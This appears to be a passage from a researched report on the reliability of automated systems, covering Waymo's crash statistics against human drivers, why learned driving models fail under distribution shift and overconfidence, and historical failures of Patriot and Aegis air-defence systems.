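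Cummings adds that Waymo cars have hit poles and gates and driven into flooded roads, which she classifies as missed detections. Lidar has difficulty detecting long, thin objects and measuring the depth of water.

Construction zones, officers and school buses are difficult in a different way because they temporarily change the rules of a road. A clearly marked lane that is open on the map may be closed today, and an officer's hand signal can override a green light. Human drivers usually understand what a road crew wants from a row of cones, even if the cones are badly placed. A car that follows its map and the usual rules can drive into an area where people are working, even if it steers perfectly.

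In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, and the cause may prove less unusual than in the other cases.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

To compare crash rates, researchers need to know how far each fleet drove. The federal crash reports don't include this, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The good safety evidence therefore covers only Waymo and can't be extended to driverless cars in general. An early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared the two main fleets in San Francisco. Waymo had 14 crashes per million driverless miles, close to the rate for Uber's human drivers, while Cruise had about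 60. Cruise's figure came from well under a million miles, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues provide the most independent comparison, in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Waymo must report even minor scrapes to the government, but people rarely report theirs. The three researchers therefore read the companies' account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. For human drivers, they used roughly 900,000 involvements in police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. They excluded freeways because Waymo did not yet drive there without a person at the wheel.

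On this count, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes causing injury was 81% lower. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 3% higher.

Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary of that paper, its cars' rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92% lower than human drivers', and their rate of injury crashes at junctions was 96% lower. The table below gives the company's later figures for crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault.

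| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

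The 95% intervals in the last column account for uncertainty in Waymo's crash counts but not in the human crash rate, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Across all crash types, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58).

Waymo bases the "expected" column on a human benchmark built from police records and mileage for the counties where it operates, restricted to passenger vehicles and the kinds of road its cars use. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. Finally, it raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

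These choices can greatly change the size of Waymo's advantage. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. They cover the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, and do not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because its cars work mostly in the busier districts, but it accounts for much of the 90% reduction the company claims in the city. Teoh and colleagues also count fewer of Waymo's injury crashes, and their figures still give a reduction of 76%.

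### Objections to the comparison

Some analysts object that Waymo picks its roads, and Quartz (2026) notes that its cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The studies partly correct for this by comparing the cars with human drivers in the same places, and Waymo's study also weights by district. But neither study adjusts for the time of day, and Waymo accepts that none of its present cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, but they had no mileage figures to correct for speed limits. Waymo's advantage on slow city streets may not carry over to fast rural roads.

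The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so Teoh and colleagues say a lower crash rate does not by itself make a car "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury than people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment. The study also relies less on Waymo's own reports, because the claims come from other people.

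Cummings's more basic objection is that remote staff interpret scenes for the cars or even drive them. She therefore calls all self-driving "human-assisted driving" and rejects any claim that AI drives better than people. Waymo answers that its remote staff supply information in unusual situations while the car keeps driving, and that an outside audit found its practice in line with industry standards. The crash figures can't settle this dispute, because they measure the cars and their helpers together. That combined measure is the right one for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would perform alone, as it might have to in a weapon that had lost contact with its operators.

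The comparison also shows little about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless Waymo cars, but human drivers would have been in only about one over 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths reliably, and it does not publish a separate figure for them. It responds that it counts deaths together with serious injuries, where the reduction is clear, and that its cars avoid speeding and drunk driving. Both points are reasonable grounds for expecting fewer deaths, but confirming this will take many more miles of driving.

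Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, nobody was in the Waymo car. Waymo points out that its figures include people outside the car and that air bags inflate whether or not the seats are occupied. Crashes in which an air bag inflated in any vehicle fell by 82%, so empty seats cannot explain most of the difference.

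Finally, much of the data comes from Waymo. The law requires it to report its crashes, and it publishes a list that outsiders can check against federal records. They can't check its mileage in the same way. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles about threefold to account for the whole 68% reduction, which is hard to believe of a company that carries paying passengers and is overseen by several regulators.

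None of these objections overturns the basic result. Waymo's cars, with their remote helpers, injure people much less often than human drivers do on city streets in warm American cities. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). There is no comparable evidence for other companies' cars.

### Good averages and elementary mistakes

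Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle the challenging situations that people face. This reasoning is sound for common situations, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car, but not for rare ones, because they barely affect the average.

In Austin, Waymo's claim about injuries and the school district's complaint about buses are both well founded. Up to June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and had about 11 injury crashes, or 0.52 per million miles. Human drivers would have had about 68, or 3.25 per million miles. Waymo's rate does not include its cars' 20 school-bus violations in the city, because no one was hurt. If one of the cars had hit a child, the rate would have risen to 0.57, still less than a fifth of the human rate.

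People crash mostly because of ordinary lapses, such as glancing at a phone, misjudging a gap or driving home after a few drinks. A driverless car that never does these things can have far fewer crashes than people, even if it sometimes drives past a stopped school bus or pulls over with someone underneath it. Waymo's cars share their software, so the company had to recall more than 3,000 of them for the school-bus mistake. One update can correct every car, but if it doesn't work, they all keep making the mistake.

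Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeway driving. The construction-zone incidents that led California to ban Waymo's cars from freeways would therefore not have changed its figures, even if they had injured someone.

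## Why do learned systems fail outside the conditions they were trained on?

A low crash rate on city streets is a poor guide to how a car will behave in a freeway construction zone. For learned software, this is because of how engineers train it.

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the right answer y, such as "pedestrian". The network f turns x into an answer f(x), and a loss function L measures how bad that answer is. In the simplest case, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training makes the average loss over the examples as small as possible. If the examples are a random sample from a distribution P, that average approximates

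E_P[L(f(x), y)]

which is the average loss to expect on examples drawn from P. Here P covers everything that shaped the collection, including the cities, seasons, cameras and times of day. Once the system is in use, its inputs come from another distribution, Q, and its users care about

E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

which is the average loss to expect in the conditions of use. Training lowers the first quantity and never touches the second. The two are equal if P and Q are the same, an assumption that rarely holds in practice, according to Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. If Q consists entirely of scenes that never occur under P, a network with no errors at all under P could be wrong every time under Q.

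Suppose an image recogniser is right 98% of the time in clear air and 40% of the time in fog. If 5% of the test images are foggy, it scores 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. In a port where half the days are foggy, it scores 69%. Scoring the foggy images separately would reveal the weakness, but testers can do this only for conditions they thought to label.

In this example, a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, and only the mix of scenes has changed. In other cases, the correct answer changes too. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a driving program trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, was placed in Boston and continued to keep left. One of its cars hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and by the end three of the four cars it controlled had collided and none had reached its goal. More data from Singapore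 would only have reinforced this behavior. After the program was adapted to Boston, all four cars arrived safely.

### Shortcuts

Training favours any pattern that lowers the average loss, even if the pattern only happens to accompany the right answer. If most of the pedestrians in a set of training images are on striped crossings, the stripes help predict pedestrians, and the trained system may give a lower score to a person on an unmarked road. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A test set drawn from the same distribution can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

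Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found a shortcut in NAVSIM, a standard test of end-to-end planners. These planners are networks that turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. NAVSIM uses recorded drives in four cities and scores each planned path from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. In NAVSIM's usual split between training and test scenes, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers redrew the split to reduce this overlap to 0.2%. They trained each planner separately on both splits and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

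Three camera-based planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after training on the redrawn version. A baseline with no sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the worst-affected planner, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, but only 0.7 elsewhere. It failed completely in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. Planners trained on the original version also predicted stretches of road that no camera could see, which they could hardly have done without memorising the place.

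There is some disagreement about how much leaving a city out of the training data affects a planner's performance there. Löwens and colleagues earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for one of the same planners, on a test that partly used artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other planners on recorded scenes and found drops of about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They leave open whether the drops would also appear in re-rendered scenes.

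Shortcuts can also make a system look more robust than it is. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model of this kind, kept about 95% of its score on driving questions when it received no image at all, apparently because it could produce plausible answers from the wording of the question. When the researchers degraded the images, people's accuracy fell but most of the models' scores barely moved, as would be expected if the models made little use of the images.

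Cummings (2021) explains brittleness differently in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. She argues that people combine what they see with what they expect, so they can infer a lane line under snow or a stop sign behind a branch, whereas learned vision only assembles patterns from the image. The networks that memorised roads don't quite fit this account, because they did fill in what their cameras could not see. But they seem to have done so largely by remembering particular places, which doesn't help in a new one.

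### Situations that hardly occur in the data

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in every 100,000 scenes. If scenes were independent, there would be a 43% chance that none of NAVSIM's 85,109 training scenes contained it, and an 89% chance that none of its 12,146 test scenes did. Even if one example were in the training set, a wrong answer would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point to the average error, so training would do little to correct it.

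Car companies have far more data than this, but there are also many kinds of rare event. Ten thousand kinds that each occur once in a million scenes would together make up 1% of driving. A company would need about 100 million scenes of ordinary driving to collect 100 examples of just one kind. Engineers therefore search their fleets' recordings for unusual scenes or create them in simulation, which deliberately changes P. This works for situations they can name. Cummings doubts how fully these methods can fill the gaps, partly because each new sensor, and each new set of conditions it meets, may require new data. Her example of a rare view is a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash, which software trained mostly on upright motorcycles may not recognise.

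### One mistake leads to the next

A car that steers badly changes what its cameras will show a moment later, whereas a photograph classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph.

Many planners learn by imitating recordings of human drivers, who mostly stay near the middle of the lane. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a small error can take the machine into a position that the human examples hardly cover. There, it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from those examples.

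Small steering errors can grow quickly. Suppose a car's planner adds a centimetre of sideways error ten times a second. If it also corrects a tenth of the existing offset at each step, the offset levels off at about 10 cm. If it corrects nothing, the car is 50 cm off after five seconds. But if the car's unfamiliar position makes the planner steer the wrong way, so that the existing offset grows by a tenth at each step, the car is 11.6 metres off after five seconds.

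*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when both the machine being controlled and the expert being copied are stable. This is a worst-case result for fairly simple learned policies. The paper also shows that imitation can avoid the problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough, which in a car would mean including recoveries from bad positions.

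A standard remedy is to let the program drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the positions it reached, and add those answers to the training data. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is difficult with old recordings because the original drivers can't be asked. The study tested planners trained on North American and Singaporean data in simulations of four German cities and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. The scores of planners that had learned by imitation fell by as much as 76%. The planners received the positions of other road users directly, so perception errors did not cause the failures.

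Canevaro and colleagues also disturbed the simulated cars' steering and acceleration. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, lost at most 8% of its score. This training probably helps because it repeatedly exposes the planner to the consequences of its own mistakes. A rule-based planner also scored much lower in the new cities, but mainly because it made less progress. It had the fewest collisions of any planner tested.

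### Why confidence gives no warning

Failures in unfamiliar conditions are more serious because learned systems often don't report low confidence when they fail. Part of the reason is how a standard classifier calculates confidence.

The network first gives each class it knows a raw score, z. It then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials:

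p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier trained to recognize only cars, pedestrians and cyclists must divide them among those three categories even when shown an overturned trailer. If its raw scores are 6, 1 and 1, it will report a car with 98.7% confidence. It will report the same confidence if the scores are 1, −4 and −4, because only the differences between scores affect the result. The lower scores might have indicated that the object resembled nothing in the training data, but the calculation discards that information.

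Adding a class for "something else" helps only to the extent that its training examples resemble the unfamiliar objects the system later encounters. Many detectors instead give each class an independent probability, so every probability can be low. An unfamiliar trailer may then get the same low scores as an empty road, as can a car hidden by glare.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

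A network's calibration depends on the distribution of its inputs as much as on the network itself. Suppose the recogniser in the fog example always outputs 95% confidence. It is right 95.1% of the time on its test set, so its calibration there is almost perfect, but in the foggy port it is right only 69% of the time. Engineers can adjust a system's confidence to fit its test data, but the adjustment is not guaranteed to hold in other conditions. The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental target recogniser.

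This kind of overconfidence appears in recent driving research. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to driving images and asked five fairly small models questions about them. Glare cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 42.1% to 29.5% on questions that required finding and counting objects, and raised its calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, which seems likely given the low accuracy, the model's average confidence was over 90% with or without the glare.

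### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have tried to build separate alarms for unfamiliar inputs. Some use the raw scores that the probability calculation discards. Others compare the network's internal description of an image with its descriptions of the training images, and go off if they differ greatly. Still others use several separately trained networks and go off when the networks disagree. All three methods have obvious weaknesses. For example, the internal description may leave out whatever makes the scene unusual, especially if the network has learned a shortcut, and networks trained on the same data may give the same wrong answer.

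For a system in use, a more direct test is whether its uncertainty is higher when it is wrong. Researchers measure this by repeatedly pairing a random wrong answer with a random right one and counting how often the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. A perfect warning signal would score 100% and a coin toss 50%. Mammen and colleagues used a signal that also accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. On questions from French driving-theory tests, it scored between 48.7% and 57.3% across all five models, on both clean and degraded images.

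The model with the lowest calibration error on those questions, DriveFusionQA-4B, also had one of the least useful warning signals. This can happen because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone pick out the mistakes. The signal worked better on the object-finding questions, where it scored as high as 67.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, but this fell to 60.0% in glare, the condition where the model made the most mistakes. These tests measured question answering rather than steering, and larger models might do better.

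Another approach is to let the network adapt while the car is driving. Fang and colleagues built a planner add-on that adjusts about 0.11% of the weights as images arrive. The adjustments are meant to make the network's perception more decisive. The add-on also compares the planner's predictions of where the car would be with where it actually went, because adapting for decisiveness alone can make the network confidently wrong. Under severe artificial disturbances, the method on average recovered 36.4% of the lost accuracy in the planned path and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collisions, so most of the damage remained. Adaptation also means that the software in the car differs slightly from the version its makers tested.

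An alarm for unfamiliar images would miss some serious failures, because a system can make the wrong decision about a familiar image. Waymo's cars, for example, generally recognised the school buses that they illegally passed. The alarm could also go off when nothing is wrong. A new advertisement on a bus may be unlike anything in the training data but make no difference to how a car should drive. An alarm that goes off for every harmless novelty is of little use, and raising its threshold makes it miss more of the images it should flag. All these difficulties arise even without an opponent who searches for inputs that the alarm will miss.

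### Will larger models and more varied data solve it?

The best argument against this pessimism is that learned systems are brittle because their training is narrow. A network trained on images from all over the world should depend less on one city's road markings or one season's light. Recent experiments give this argument considerable support.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, used an image generator to add conditions such as heavy rain, snow, dust and dusk to recorded drives while keeping the roads and traffic almost the same. The scores of three ordinary planners fell by 5.8% to 10.1% in styles that were new to them. The researchers then replaced each planner's image-processing network with DINOv3, a large vision model trained on a very broad collection of images, and kept its weights fixed. The drops shrank to between 0.7% and 1.0%. Training the original planners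 on some of the altered images helped less, leaving drops of 3.1% to 5.3% in the unseen styles. In one respect the test was easier than real snow for all the planners, because real snow also covers lane lines and the generated snow was meant to leave the layout intact.

Broader training also helps with new places, but the results are less consistent. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained planners in one city and tested them in another. When a planner using a standard image network was trained in Boston, the average error in its planned path rose from 0.60 metres there to 5.86 metres in Singapore, more than the width of a lane. Its collision rate rose about 19-fold, from 0.32% to 6.19%. When the planner was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the path error rose by only 28%.

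A different network, first trained on unlabelled driving images, had almost no performance gap between Boston and Singapore. Its path error rose from 0.79 to 0.95 metres and its collision rate fell from 0.65% to 0.49%. But the same design trained in Singapore had a path error of 2.50 metres there, nearly three times that of the standard network. The unlabelled images also came from a collection recorded in both cities, so the network may already have been exposed to the "new" city.

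*TerraZero* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for driving on the other side of the road. Its software learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation. A version trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. The researchers attribute this to training that varied the cars' handling and rewarded progress along whatever road they were on, which suggests that what a system practises and is rewarded for can matter as much as where its data come from. The experiment tested driving habits rather than vision, but it shows that a change of side doesn't have to cause the head-on collision in the Boston simulation.

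Driving systems with better average scores still have large failures in difficult scenes. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained planners to match the internal image descriptions of large vision models. Scores on ordinary scenes rose by 5.4 to 10.9 points. When they used a large model with random weights instead, scores fell slightly, so the benefit came from what the vision models had learned and not just from the extra training target.

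On a set of hard scenes, the best planner's score rose from 32.8 to 49.2. Even a rule-based planner with perfect information about its surroundings scored only 56.6. In a simulator that the planners had not trained in, where other cars react to them, the best overall score rose from 22.2 to 28.6. On that simulator's most extreme scenes, one of the three planners did slightly worse than before.

Bad weather can also raise a learned planner's collision rate. In simulated snow, rain and fog, the planner in *GraphWorld* (2026) had about twice the collision rate it had with clean images. That was still about half the rate of an older planner in the same conditions.

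A large model can also lose the benefit of its broad training when engineers adapt it to a particular job. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that retraining the whole image network on driving data makes it too specialised. Wang and colleagues measured this with a smaller version of DINOv3. Retraining raised the planner's score on the ordinary test from 86.4 to 86.8, so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the retrained version. But retraining also made the planner more brittle, increasing its drop in unfamiliar styles from 2.2% to 7.5%.

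A weapons developer could make the same mistake. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If engineers keep tuning it until it passes those tests, it may perform worse in the tropics, even though its original training data included them.

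## Why do rule-based weapons also fail in ways nobody predicted?

A rule-based weapon has no training data, but its engineers still write the rules for a particular setting. For the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, that setting was Cold War Europe. Its designers expected Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army left batteries running for days in fixed positions to intercept Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

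### A clock that ran slow

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar picked up a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and ignored echoes from outside that area, called the range gate. An object inside the range gate counted as a confirmed Scud. The computer calculated the range gate's position from the object's speed and the time since the last detection.

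The battery's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university teaching page, works out that cutting off the rest made the stored number too small by about 0.000000095. The calculated time therefore fell behind by about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. One hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so the gap after that long was

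3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far the window moved as the gap grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (Scud now outside the window) |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. GAO's distances imply that the missile was travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. Even at the lower speed that the audit gives elsewhere, 3,750 mph, the window would have been off by about 575 metres.

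A slow clock should not have caused a miss by itself, because the window depends on the time between two radar pulses, and both readings were slow by the same proportion. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explained in 1992 what else had gone wrong. Write ε for that proportion, about one part in a million. If the pulses arrive at true times t₁ and t₂, the computer gets an interval of

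t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε)

For pulses a second apart, the error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels some 2 millimetres. But when programmers adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not put it in all of them. Subtracting an old-style reading from an accurate one gives

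t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

and the extra term grows for as long as the battery runs. After 100 hours, t₁ is 360,000 seconds and εt₁ is 0.34 seconds. Either conversion, used throughout the program, would have kept the window in place. The half-finished improvement turned a harmless error into a fatal one.

The designers had not foreseen this, but by the time of the attack the Army had enough information to predict it. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which at that rate would take 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that other crews were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, they told crews that "very long run times" could shift the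 window, but did not say how long that was. Crews could have reset the clock by switching a battery off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Even with an accurate clock, the Patriot might not have saved the barracks. A congressional panel concluded in 1992 that Patriots had downed no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

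Written rules did make the failure easier to investigate. GAO's staff could read the machine instructions that caused the error and check the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

### An aircraft that fitted the description of a missile

The Dhahran battery missed an incoming missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite error, twice firing at missiles that did not exist and killing three friendly airmen.

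In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them all. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the Patriot crew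 had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The friend-or-foe check should have prevented the shot, but it failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft that can't identify themselves. The battery could send the encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The US investigation found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

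After this, commanders required batteries to keep their launchers on standby, even with the software in automatic mode, so that nothing would fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard led to the second shootdown.

On 2 April, the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires without a further command, and the first available one did. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched with its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his carrier. The automatic mode and the standby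 rule each made sense, but together they meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused one to fire.

The official account of this shootdown is less detailed. US Central Command said that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reprints. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that Central Command's public summary did not say why. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review in 2005 that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. If he was right, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because the same interference could have produced both reports.

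The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's whole record in the invasion and judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and a probable ninth. The board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns. Being able to read a system's rules helps investigators less when nobody recorded the system's inputs.

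The board did identify several shortcomings. Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Batteries also received little information from other radars. Finally, the Patriot ran largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Raytheon, the main contractor, stressed to MIT Technology Review that the first two problems were not limited to the Patriot.

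### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

During the 30 days of the invasion, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 individual missions, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The base rate, or the proportion of real targets among everything a system examines, was about one in 4,500. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes the shootdowns partly to this imbalance.

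Suppose that a system recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It is right about 99.9% of the aircraft, yet it produces 41 false targets beside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at every target would be shooting at its own side 82% of the time. More generally, if f is the rate of false alarms per sortie, the share of alarms that are real is

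9 / (9 + 41,000f)

| False alarms per sortie | False targets | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 90% |

The same rules would work well in a different war. If an enemy launched 900 missiles while friendly aircraft flew 1,000 sorties, a system with one false alarm per thousand sorties would produce one false target alongside 900 real ones. Firing automatically might then be sensible. According to Hawley, the Patriot's automatic mode was based on the logic of Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very few friendly aircraft fly.

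The Patriots' error rate in 2003 depends heavily on the denominator. They shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. Sorties are also a rough measure of how often a mistake could have happened. With some 60 batteries scanning the sky, the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone.

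When real threats are rare, commanders can tighten the rules for firing without improving the software. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. If Patriots couldn't tell an aircraft from a missile, he argued, they needed much stricter rules of engagement. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get that authorisation. No more missiles came, so the coalition never found out how much the restriction would have weakened its missile defence.

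### Two shootdowns at sea

On 3 July 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked and classified targets and matched weapons to them. The official inquiry found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators blamed the disaster mainly on human error under stress.

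Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, reexamines the case in *Machine Failing* and puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. Its screens showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for displaying the rate of change.

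Ding also discusses the possibility that the Aegis software gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. Alternatively, someone may have misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. Nobody has settled which happened. In either case, the sensors worked and the crew made the final mistake, but the designers had made that mistake easier to make.

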